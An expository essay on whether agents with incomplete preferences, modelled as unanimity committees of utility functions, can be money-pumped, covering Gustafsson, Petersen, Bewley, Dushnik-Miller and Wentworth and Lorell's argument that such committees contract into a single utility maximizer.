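# Committees that require unanimity and utility functions as models of preferences that cannot be exploited

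## Preferences, utility functions and exploitation

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and in much of philosophy. It describes an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, using a probability for each possible event and a utility (a score) for each possible outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each utility by its probability. Part of the theory's authority comes from the claim that an agent whose choices can't be described this way will sometimes end up with less of what it wants than it could have had, and that a shrewd trader may be able to bring this about deliberately.

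A rival model replaces the single agent with a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. Such a committee can leave two options unranked, which a single utility function cannot do. Theorists disagree about whether this puts the committee at a disadvantage and whether it would remain a committee for long.

### Preference gaps

Suppose we know, for any two options, whether an agent likes the first at least as much as the second. If it likes X at least as much as Y, but not Y at least as much as X, then it strictly prefers X. If it likes each at least as much as the other, it is indifferent. If it likes neither at least as much as the other, it has a preference gap. People tend to skip this last case in everyday talk about preference.

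An observer can't tell from a single choice whether an agent has a gap in its preferences between the options or is indifferent between them, because in either case the agent has to take one and picks arbitrarily. The observer can tell the two apart by making one option slightly better and offering the choice again.

Most people are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a bill is added to the first pot, they prefer it, and if one is removed, they prefer the second, so any change in the amount breaks the tie. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference. Adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away may not give them a preference, because a dollar doesn't make the two easier to compare. Such a gap in someone's preferences differs from indifference because it persists through some small changes, though a large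 enough sum might settle the choice.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) calls an improved version of an option a sweetening and a worsened version a souring. By his definition, a gap between two options must persist under some sourings. He includes this requirement because gaps would otherwise differ from ties only in name. If we relabelled as gaps all the ties of an agent that fits expected utility theory perfectly, the agent would choose as before and be no easier to exploit.

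### What a utility function requires

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. To compare risky options, one multiplies the utility u(o) of each outcome o by the probability p(o) that the option gives it, and adds up the results. An agent maximizes expected utility if it likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o).

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Someone offers to take an apple from the agent and toss a fair coin, giving it an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than 1, so the agent should trade the apple. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would not change any of the agent's choices, so the units have no meaning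 of their own.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such a function describes an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. In the axioms below, a lottery is any option whose outcomes have known probabilities, including one with a single possible outcome.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
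- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

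A preference gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent it. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a utility function ranks every pair of options, including pairs that the agent does not rank. Giving both sides of the gap the same number does not work either. The egg would have the same utility as the album, and so would the egg with a dollar added. The egg would therefore have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the agent prefers to have the dollar. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the same proof with pizza toppings.

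Completeness does not require an agent to have a finished ranking of everything. Gustafsson compares an agent with complete preferences to a pocket calculator, which stores no table of sums but has a method for working out any sum on request.

### A cycle with a fee

The best-known argument that bad preferences cost money concerns cycles. Gustafsson retells a version that goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. An academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The academic will not go down one rank for an extra $500, and so prefers A to B and B to C, but will go down two ranks for an extra $1,000, and so prefers C to A.

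The academic pays the dean $20 to replace A with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and a third $20 to replace B with A. The academic now holds the original contract and has $60 less. The academic's preferences haven't changed, so the dean can start again. This is a money pump, a series of offers that leaves an agent with something it likes less than what it could have kept. No utility function can represent the academic's preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

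This version of the story proves less than it seems to, because the academic did not know which offers were coming, and losing money to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. An academic who knew the whole sequence could reason backwards from the last offer. After swapping C for B, the academic would pay again to swap B for A, ending up with A and two more fees paid. Keeping C is better than that, so the academic would pay $20 once and be content to stop at C.

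Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave contract A alone. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if the academic refuses that too, the dean will offer C for A. The academic knows all this. At the last offer, the academic would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the academic would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and the academic would choose A less $20 if the fee is small enough. The academic thus acts on a preference at every step, with full knowledge and foresight, and still pays for a contract that was free to keep.

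### Forced losses, permitted losses and missed gains

A strategy is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another plan that was open to it. Paying the dean to go away is a dominated strategy, and the academic's own preferences compel it. Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump "forcing". An agent with a preference gap between two options may take either, so it can end up following a dominated plan, but its preferences don't compel it to, and it could equally well have followed a harmless one.

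Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, names two standards of conduct that correspond to this difference. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, but not every unexploitable agent is opportunistic, because an agent can accept a sure loss that its preferences don't force it to take.

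How much a merely permitted loss matters is debatable. An exploiter can't rely on it for profit, because the victim may stop halfway and leave him with an ordinary swap. Gustafsson grants this, but holds that an agent who completes the trades has still paid for something it could have kept for nothing, and that this is irrational whether or not anyone planned it. Missed gains are harder to notice, because the agent ends with what it had at the start, even though it could have had something better.

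### Two decision trees

Two short series of offers, each made to a committee of two members, distinguish these failures. Each pair of scores below gives the first member's utility, then the second's. The committee strictly prefers one outcome to another if at least one member scores higher and neither scores lower.

In the sweetening tree, the committee starts with A, with scores (3, 1). It may swap A for B, with scores (1, 5). If it does, it may then swap B for A+, with scores (4, 2). The souring tree begins the same way, but the last offer is A-, with scores (2, 0). The committee knows from the start which tree it is in.

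| Plan | Sweetening tree | Souring tree |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A (3, 1) | A (3, 1) |
| Accept the first swap, refuse the second | B (1, 5) | B (1, 5) |
| Accept both swaps | A+ (4, 2) | A- (2, 0) |
| Dominated plan | Refuse the first swap | Accept both swaps |

The committee has a gap between A and B because switching from A to B loses the first member two points and gains the second four. The gap passes the sweetening test because both members prefer A+ to A, but they still disagree about A+ versus B and about A- versus B. Adding the members' points together would close the gap, with A totalling 4 and B totalling 6. But that would amount to adopting a single utility function for the whole committee, and the set-up does not specify that a point for one member is worth a point for the other.

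Neither tree is forcing. The committee does not rank the two outcomes it compares at each offer, so its preferences permit it to accept or refuse. It is therefore unexploitable in both trees whatever it does, and the trees test only whether it is opportunistic. It fails this test if it ends with A- in the souring tree, which is a sure loss, or stays with A in the sweetening tree, which is a missed gain. A committee that vetoes every swap that would hurt a member keeps A in both trees, so it avoids the loss in the souring tree but misses the gain in the sweetening tree.

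Gustafsson thinks agents with gaps are more vulnerable to exploitation than this suggests. He argues that a careful agent should refuse the first swap in the souring tree, and he then constructs a longer tree, with four offers, in which the same caution makes the agent pay for what it already has. The construction assumes that only the options still available affect what it is rational to choose, so an option the agent has already turned down no longer counts. An agent that holds itself to a plan rejects this assumption.

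### The coherence argument

One argument for expected utility starts from losses of this kind. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a trader named Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, a loss of three apples, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three. Yudkowsky claims that whenever no consistent set of relative values could explain a person's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left the person with more of one good and no less of any other. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines a coherence theorem as any result of this form, in which an agent incurs some penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour can be viewed as consistent in some respect.

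Writers on artificial intelligence have used such results to predict what very capable machines would be like. The argument has three lines:

1. An agent that no one can represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So it is possible to represent sufficiently capable agents as maximizing expected utility.

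Unanimity committees challenge the first line of argument, and there are three main positions on them. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that a committee is a sound alternative to a single utility maximizer, because only cyclic preferences provably waste resources and a committee can have gaps in its preferences without having cycles. Wentworth withdrew this claim in 2023. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and would keep making such agreements until one utility function described the whole committee. Petersen argues that the gaps can stay if the agent compares whole plans before it moves, discards the dominated ones and picks freely among the rest. In the sweetening tree, the 2019 committee keeps A and misses the gain. The 2023 committee reaches A+ because the first member has agreed not to block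 the move to B and the second has agreed not to block the move away from B. Petersen's planner may end with either A+ or B, since it prefers no available option to either of them.

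## How a committee with vetoes represents incomplete preferences

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) begins its case for committees with an agent choosing pizzas. The agent prefers pepperoni, mushroom or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. It has no stable preference between pepperoni and mushroom. If it has a pizza with one of these toppings, it won't trade it for a pizza with the other.

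A committee of two behaves the same way. The first member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the second wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni.

| Pizza | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

Under the veto rule, the committee judges each offered swap separately against what it now holds, and refuses if any member would lose. If it holds pepperoni, it accepts a pizza with both toppings but refuses mushroom, because the first member's utility would drop from 1 to 0. If it holds mushroom, the second member blocks a swap to pepperoni. A preference gap between two options therefore means that the committee keeps whichever one it has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for as long as the swaps were free.

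Wentworth considers whether the agent might have a hidden preference between the two toppings. He describes what he calls a weak utility function, which gives the higher number to the preferred option wherever the agent has a preference. Numbering the pizzas cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3 meets that condition, but so does swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Anyone who used the first numbering to predict behaviour would expect the agent to give up pepperoni for mushroom, but the agent refuses, as the committee model predicts.

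### From a preference graph to a committee

Wentworth claims that a committee can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options. We can draw an agent's preferences as a dot for each option and an arrow from one option to another that the agent likes better. The agent prefers B to A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. Wentworth calls its preferences consistent if no path leads back to where it began.

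The mathematics behind this claim dates from 1941, when Dushnik and Miller proved in *Partially Ordered Sets* that some collection of complete rankings captures any such pattern of preferences exactly. Their proof uses a result that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. For any two options that the agent doesn't rank, there are two complete rankings that agree with all the agent's preferences, one putting the first option above the second and the other putting the second above the first. The committee has one member for each of these rankings, and a member's utility for an option is its position in the ranking, counted from the bottom. If the agent prefers X to Y, every member ranks X above Y, so nobody objects to swapping Y for X. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, at least one member objects to the swap in each direction.

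The pizza agent has only one unranked pair, so this method gives it two members. From worst to best, the first member ranks the pizzas as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both toppings, and the second ranks them as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both toppings. If each member scores a pizza by its position in the ranking, starting from zero, cheese gets (0, 0), pepperoni (2, 1), mushroom (1, 2) and both toppings (3, 3). Both members now gain from every swap the committee accepts, whereas in the earlier version the mushroom lover accepts a move from cheese to pepperoni without gaining from it. The two committees make the same choices among these four pizzas.

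The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is often far smaller than the number the proof produces. T. Hiraguchi proved in 1951, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set*, that a committee never needs more members than there are options in the largest group in which the agent ranks no two. For the pizzas, that group is pepperoni and mushroom, so two members are enough. Dushnik and Miller also found that two members suffice if and only if each option can be assigned an interval on a line so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the preferred option's interval contains the other's. Cheese could be the interval from 2 to 3, pepperoni from 1 to 3, mushroom from 2 to 4, and both toppings from 1 to 4.

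Some preferences can be represented only by a committee with many members. Dushnik and Miller gave an example for every possible number of members, which can be described with pizzas. Suppose a menu has at least three toppings, and the only pizzas are those with exactly one topping and those missing exactly one. The agent prefers one pizza to another if it has all of the other's toppings and at least one more. The agent doesn't rank the pizza with only olives against the pizza with everything but olives, so some member must prefer the one with only olives. The same is true for every other topping.

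No single member can do this for two toppings. Suppose a member did it for both olives and onions. It would rank the pizza with only olives above the pizza with everything but olives. That second pizza includes onions, so the member would rank it above the pizza with only onions. Likewise, it would rank the pizza with only onions above the pizza with everything but onions, and that pizza above the one with only olives. The pizza with only olives would then rank above itself, which is impossible, so the committee needs a separate member for each topping.

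This example has half as many members as options, which would be absurdly many if the options were complete descriptions of the world. Preferences with a simpler structure need far fewer members. Twenty toppings make 1,048,576 different pizzas, but twenty members, one for each topping, can represent an agent that always prefers additional toppings and has no other preferences.

Wentworth notes that the committee may need infinitely many members if there are infinitely many options. He doesn't discuss a further complication, which is that Dushnik and Miller give each member a ranking, and a ranking of uncountably many options may not correspond to any utility function. The standard example ranks the points of a square by horizontal position and uses vertical position only to break ties. No assignment of real numbers to the points preserves that order.

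### Why no series of trades can exploit the committee

Let u_i(X) be the utility of option X to member i, and let S(X) be the sum of all the members' utilities for X. Under the veto rule, the committee swaps X for Y only if u_i(Y) ≥ u_i(X) for every member i. An accepted swap therefore can't lower S, and it raises S if any member gains.

Now suppose that a trader leads the committee through a series of accepted swaps, from X₀ to X₁ and so on up to X_k. Then

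S(X₀) ≤ S(X₁) ≤ … ≤ S(X_k).

If the committee disprefers X_k to X₀, at least one member scores lower on X_k and none scores higher, so S(X_k) < S(X₀), which contradicts the line above. The committee therefore can't end up with something worse than what it started with or any option it held along the way. It also can't return to an option if any member has gained since the committee last held it, because the same option would then need a higher sum than before. Charging fees doesn't help the trader, because any money a member cares about is part of what the committee holds.

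The proof adds the members' utilities together, but the committee never uses this sum to choose. The argument therefore doesn't assume that a point for one member is worth the same as a point for another, and it would still hold if one member's utilities were multiplied by a thousand. The proof assumes that the members' utilities stay fixed and that the committee can always refuse an offer and keep what it has.

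The proof doesn't cover options that the committee could have had but never held, which is why the veto rule avoids the loss in the souring tree but misses the gain in the sweetening tree. In both trees, the first member vetoes the swap of A for B, so the committee never reaches the second offer. Even if the committee had started the souring tree with B, the second member would have vetoed the swap to A-.

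The committee knows which tree it is in, but the veto rule does not use this knowledge, because it compares B only with A. A committee of this kind can pass up a gain that all its members want. Wentworth's 2019 statement that the pizza committee "does not throw away resources" is true of the resources it already holds, but not of such gains.

The economist Truman Bewley had come across the same drawback decades earlier. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, describes people who can't settle on a single probability for an uncertain event. Such a person prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability they consider reasonable. Under an assumption Bewley calls inertia, the person stays with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. If we think of each probability as a committee member, this is the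 veto rule with members who disagree about how likely things are instead of about what they want.

In one of Bewley's examples, a borrower will earn 3 units next period if things go badly and 5 if they go well. The borrower thinks the chance of a bad outcome is between 1/6 and 1/3. Borrowing 2 units now is a reasonable plan if the borrower ignores the possibility of a later insurance offer. An insurer then offers 2 units in the bad case in exchange for 1 in the good case. Some insurance is worth buying if the probability of a bad outcome is 1/3, but not if it is 1/6, so the borrower declines.

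A better plan for the borrower would have been to borrow slightly more at the start and buy a matching amount of insurance if anyone offered it. Bewley calculates that this plan has a higher expected utility under every probability from 1/6 to 1/3, however small the chance of an offer. As in the sweetening tree, members who would block the second step alone would all have agreed to the two steps together. Bewley concludes that it isn't rational to ignore the possible offer. He defends inertia mainly for situations in which a person couldn't have planned for everything.

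### Preferences that depend on the path

Wentworth's second argument for committees is that they can represent preferences that depend on how the agent reached its current state. In his example, someone prefers New York to Boston after just coming from Washington, DC, but prefers Boston to New York after just coming from Philadelphia. An observer who records only the cities' names will see this person switch from Boston to New York on one trip and from New York to Boston on another, which looks like a cycle.

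The cycle disappears once the description of each option includes the route. This gives four options instead of two, and the traveller has two preferences, one within each route. The traveller can't change whether they came from Washington or Philadelphia, so they never have to compare options across the two routes. Two members are enough to represent these preferences, for example with the following utilities.

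| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from Washington | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from Washington | 2 | 4 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 4 | 2 |

Both members prefer New York on the route from Washington and Boston on the route from Philadelphia, and they disagree about every comparison between the routes. Wentworth calls the route a hidden state, meaning an internal variable that affects the agent's later preferences but isn't apparent from its visible position. He also treats the distribution of wealth among traders in a market as a hidden state.

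Without some restriction, this method would make any behaviour look consistent. The academic in the earlier example paid the dean $60 in fees and ended up with the original contract. If we treat "contract A after three swaps" and "contract A at the outset" as different options that the academic doesn't compare, the academic's preferences contain no cycle, but the academic is still $60 poorer. The method is informative only if we limit it to facts that the agent can't trade, such as where it came from, and still compare options that differ in things it can trade, such as money. The academic prefers contract A to contract A with $60 less, and including that preference restores the cycle.

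### Committees that choose between lotteries

When the options are gambles, the sizes of the members' utilities matter as well as their order. The two pizza committees above agree about every certain pizza, but they can disagree about a gamble. Suppose each holds a pepperoni pizza, and someone offers to swap it for a gamble with a 70% chance of both toppings and a 30% chance of plain cheese. In the committee whose scores are all 0 or 1, the pepperoni lover's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.7, so that member vetoes the gamble. In the other committee, pepperoni scores (2, 1) and the gamble is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to each member, so both accept.

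Wentworth left uncertainty out of his 2019 argument. He conjectured that a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities and utilities, could represent any system that is efficient and not exploitable even when outcomes are uncertain. He called this a wide-open problem, though economists had been working on a large part of it since the 1960s.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern themselves doubted that the completeness axiom was realistic (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for ideal reasoning. His utility function is what Wentworth calls weak. If one lottery is preferred to another, it has a higher expected utility,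 but the converse need not hold. One of the theorems was false as first stated, and Aumann published a correction in 1964. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

The result closest to Wentworth's conjecture is a theorem that Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates and extends it. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when

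Σ u(z) · p(z) ≥ Σ u(z) · q(z) for every u in U,

where the sums run over the outcomes z. This is a unanimity committee whose members all maximize expected utility. The converse holds too: any such committee has preferences that satisfy those axioms.

A finite committee is always enough for finitely many certain options, but it may not be for lotteries over as few as four outcomes. The set of utility functions can have a curved boundary, like a disc, and no finite number of corners will generate a disc. Leonetti proves that the theorem extends to lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from a countably infinite set, but fails when the set of prizes is uncountable unless one strengthens the continuity assumption. McCarthy and colleagues find similar failures in a more general setting, and show that an extra axiom limiting the complexity of the preferences prevents these failures.

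In the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, the members agree about the probabilities but have different utility functions. In Bewley's theory, they share a utility function but assign different probabilities, which each member updates by Bayes' rule. Wentworth's conjecture needs members who can differ in both their utilities and their probabilities.

Robert Nau's paper *The shape of incomplete preferences* deals with that case. If we drop completeness and also allow the value of an outcome to depend on the circumstances, as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather, then a set of probability distributions, each paired with a utility function, represents the preferences. But we can't infer a member's beliefs from its pair, because halving the probability of rain and doubling the utility of everything that happens in the rain would leave the member's choices unchanged. To obtain members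 whose utilities don't vary with the circumstances, Nau has to strengthen one of the other axioms.

These results settle much of the representation question in Wentworth's conjecture. A suitable committee generally exists if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness. The results leave two other parts of the conjecture open. They don't establish whether an agent must satisfy those axioms to avoid exploitation, because they assume independence instead of deriving it from the losses of agents that violate it. They also describe preferences at a single moment, without a hidden state that changes as the agent makes choices.

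The veto rule itself still prevents exploitation when outcomes are uncertain. If each member updates its probabilities correctly and blocks any swap that lowers its expected utility, no member expects at the start that the series of swaps will leave it worse off than refusing them all. A member may still lose through bad luck, but no trader can arrange a series of swaps that guarantees it a loss.

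### Whether the members are real

A theorem of this kind proves that utility functions exist that fit an agent's preferences, but not that the agent has parts that hold those utilities. For example, the first member of the traveller's committee would always rather have come from Philadelphia, but this preference needn't correspond to anything the traveller wants.

A single person can have preference gaps, perhaps because they lack information or haven't had time to work out a comparison. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes people who consider several utility functions reasonable for making a decision and reach no overall judgment when these conflict. Such people will give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another, so they are reluctant to trade in much the way a committee with vetoes is. In other cases the committee has actual members, such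 as the people affected by public policies that a government compares using unanimous benefit.

Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee, and bets that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several negotiating optimizers than like one. This bet goes beyond representing preferences and makes a claim about the brain's internal structure. The theorems would apply equally well to an agent without that structure, so they don't support the bet, and evidence for it would have to come from studying brains.

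A defender of committees can reply that an agent can also fit expected utility theory without having a utility function written down inside it, and economists still find the theory useful. This is a good reply when the question is exploitation, because the proof above depends only on which swaps the agent accepts. It is less helpful when an argument relies on what the committee members do among themselves. If the members are only a way of writing down preferences, they can't sign the contracts that Wentworth and Lorell's later argument depends on.

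An agent with a preference gap between two options also doesn't have to stick with the one it has. It could have the pizza committee's preferences and still swap pepperoni for mushroom on a whim. An agent that swaps this freely across every gap might go from A to B and then to A- in the souring tree. Bewley says explicitly that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it. The theorems therefore show that a committee can represent the agent's preferences, but the veto rule that prevents exploitation has to be assumed separately.

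### More than one committee for the same preferences

Even if we take the members seriously, an agent's choices may not reveal what the members want. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday by the sea, in the mountains or in a city, and refuses to exchange any of them for another. Its committee might have one member who ranks them sea, mountains, city and another who ranks them in the reverse order. It might instead have one member who ranks them mountains, sea, city and another who reverses that order. Both committees veto every swap, so nobody could tell them apart by offering swaps. Yet the natural compromise is the mountains for the first committee and the sea for the second.

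Offering gambles narrows the possibilities a good deal. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok includes a uniqueness result, which Leonetti extends to countable sets of outcomes. Roughly, two committees have the same preferences over lotteries only if rescaling, shifting and averaging their members' utility functions produces the same set of functions for both committees. For example, adding a third member whose utility is the average of the other two members' utilities would not change the pizza committee's preferences, because whenever the new member objected to a swap, at least one of the others would object as well.

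We can still rescale a member's utilities. If we multiply the pepperoni lover's utilities by ten, that member votes as before on every pizza and every gamble, so the committee's preferences stay the same. Those preferences therefore don't determine how large a gain for one member would make up for a given loss to another.

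## The case that a committee will become a single utility maximizer

The 2019 committee can pass up gains that all its members want. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in conversation with Wentworth that members who noticed such gains would find a way to take them. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, he persuaded Wentworth that a group of utility maximizers would sign contracts with one another until the group behaved like a single maximizer.

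Suppose a stranger offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $2 and Bob gains $5, and later offers them the same deal with the roles reversed. Under the veto rule, Alice blocks one deal and Bob blocks the other, so neither gains anything. If they had agreed beforehand to accept both, each would be $3 richer. An agreement would help even if the stranger offered only one of the deals, chosen by a coin flip. If both promised before the flip not to block the deal, each would gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = $1.50 on average. The members of the 2019 committee can't make such a promise, because they vote on one swap at a time.

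Wentworth and Soares left the argument there for more than a year. Wentworth returned to it with David Lorell after the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that people could reliably shut down. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences follows a dominated strategy, because it could satisfy its original preferences better by committing in advance to more complete ones.

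### The pizza contract

Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to choose a pizza together.

| Pizza | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both like cheese least and sausage most, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, since David likes it better than either mushroom or pepperoni and John likes it less than either. The committee therefore has a preference gap between mushroom and anchovy, and the gap remains if we replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both like better.

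From time to time, someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with a randomly chosen one. Under the veto rule, John blocks a change from mushroom to anchovy because he would lose a point, and David blocks a change from anchovy to pepperoni for the same reason. Together, the two changes would take them from mushroom to pepperoni and leave each of them a point better off.

Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract. John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. The contract may require David to give up his veto only with some probability, in which case a random draw at signing decides whether he does, and the result binds him permanently.

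Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate what the contract is worth, but we can if we make the example more specific. Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. They always accept sausage and never give it up, so they end with sausage if at least one offer is sausage. The probability of this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, with or without the contract.

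Under the veto rule, they end with mushroom if they pick it up at some point and then receive no offer of pepperoni or sausage. They can pick it up at the first, second or third offer, so the probability is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.104.

Once John has given up his veto, the committee also switches from mushroom to anchovy when anchovy is offered. Each 0.6 in the sum becomes 0.4, and the probability of ending with mushroom falls to 0.056.

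John's concession alone would raise the probability of ending with anchovy from 0.168 to 0.224. If David always gave up his veto as well, it would fall to 0.152. To bring it back to 0.168, David should give up his veto with probability

(0.224 − 0.168) / (0.224 − 0.152) = 7/9.

| Result | Veto rule | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cheese | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Probability of mushroom | 0.104 | 0.056 |
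| Probability of pepperoni | 0.232 | 0.280 |
| Probability of anchovy | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Probability of sausage | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.072 |

The contract moves a probability of 0.048 from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, though the gain is small here. Nobody has to decide whether a point of utility for David is worth a point for John. The same contract would still help both of them if we replaced their utilities with any other numbers that kept each member's ranking of the pizzas.

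### Why the contract includes a random draw

In this example, John and David would both do better than under the veto rule if they gave up their vetoes, even without the draw. David's expected utility would be 3.056 and John's would be 3.104.

This isn't always the case. Suppose instead that each offer is pepperoni with probability 0.6 and each of the other pizzas with probability 0.1. If both gave up their vetoes, David would often have to give up anchovy for pepperoni and would rarely get anchovy in place of mushroom. His expected utility would fall from 2.618 to 2.552, so he wouldn't sign.

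He would sign if the probability of having to give up his veto were only 1/7. The probability of anchovy would stay at 0.091, as under the veto rule, while a probability of 0.006 would move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each member would gain 0.006 in expected utility. The draw thus lets the members adjust the size of a concession they could otherwise make only in full or not at all.

### From one contract to complete preferences

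Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers some option Y to another option X but has no preference between a third option Z and either of them. The agent therefore has a preference gap, rather than a tie, between X and Z. In the pizza example, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy.

They claim that such an agent can always gain from a contract like John and David's. Let p be the probability that the contract allows swaps of X for Z, and q the probability that it allows swaps of Z for Y. Raising p makes the agent more likely to end up with Z, and raising q makes it less likely. Setting aside the case in which the probability of Z is unchanged, there are two cases when p and q are both 1: Z is either more likely than before or less likely.

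- If Z is more likely than under the veto rule, keep q at 1 and lower p. By the time p reaches 0, Z is less likely than under the veto rule.
- If Z is less likely than under the veto rule, keep p at 1 and lower q. By the time q reaches 0, Z is more likely than under the veto rule.

In both cases, the probability of Z changes continuously from one side of its original value to the other, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal that value at some point. At that point, the agent ends up with Z as often as before, but with Y more often and X less often.

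The argument must also show why an agent with no such gaps has a utility function. Suppose an agent's preferences over finitely many options contain no cycles and aren't strongly incomplete. If the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, it has none between X and Z either. Otherwise it would rank X and Z but have no preference between Y and either of them, which is strong incompleteness.

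The options therefore fall into groups. The agent has no preference between options in the same group but always has one between options in different groups. Suppose it prefers X to Y, and Y′ is in the same group as Y. It must have a preference between X and Y′. If it preferred Y′ to X, it would prefer Y′ to Y, but it has no preference between those two. It therefore prefers X to Y′. By the same reasoning, it prefers everything in X's group to everything in Y's. We can number the groups from worst to best and use each group's number as the utility of every option in it.

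A single contract gives John and David's committee preferences that a utility function can represent, however the draw turns out. With probability 7/9, both give up their vetoes, and the committee ranks the pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. With probability 2/9, David keeps his veto. The committee then has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but it prefers sausage to both and both to mushroom, so a utility function can give pepperoni and anchovy the same value.

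If the menu also included pepperoni with a dollar attached, the tie between pepperoni and anchovy in the second outcome would be a preference gap. David would still refuse to give up anchovy for pepperoni and a dollar, assuming he values the dollar at less than a point, and John would refuse the reverse. The members could then gain from another contract.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members have a reason to sign further contracts as long as any gaps remain in the committee's preferences. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, and only preferences that fit a utility function are stable.

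The numbered groups rank outcomes that are certain to happen but don't determine how the agent chooses between gambles. For the agent to maximize expected utility, its preferences must also satisfy independence and continuity. When a reader asked about independence in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it much.

### What Wentworth and Lorell leave unproved

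Wentworth and Lorell present *Why Not Subagents?* as an intuitive sketch and ask others to make it rigorous. In the comments, Lorell notes that the argument doesn't cover swaps with zero probability. A reader raises the case of changes that no later swap can undo, such as one member's death. Wentworth accepts that if a swap can never happen, the members may be indifferent to a contract that permits it.

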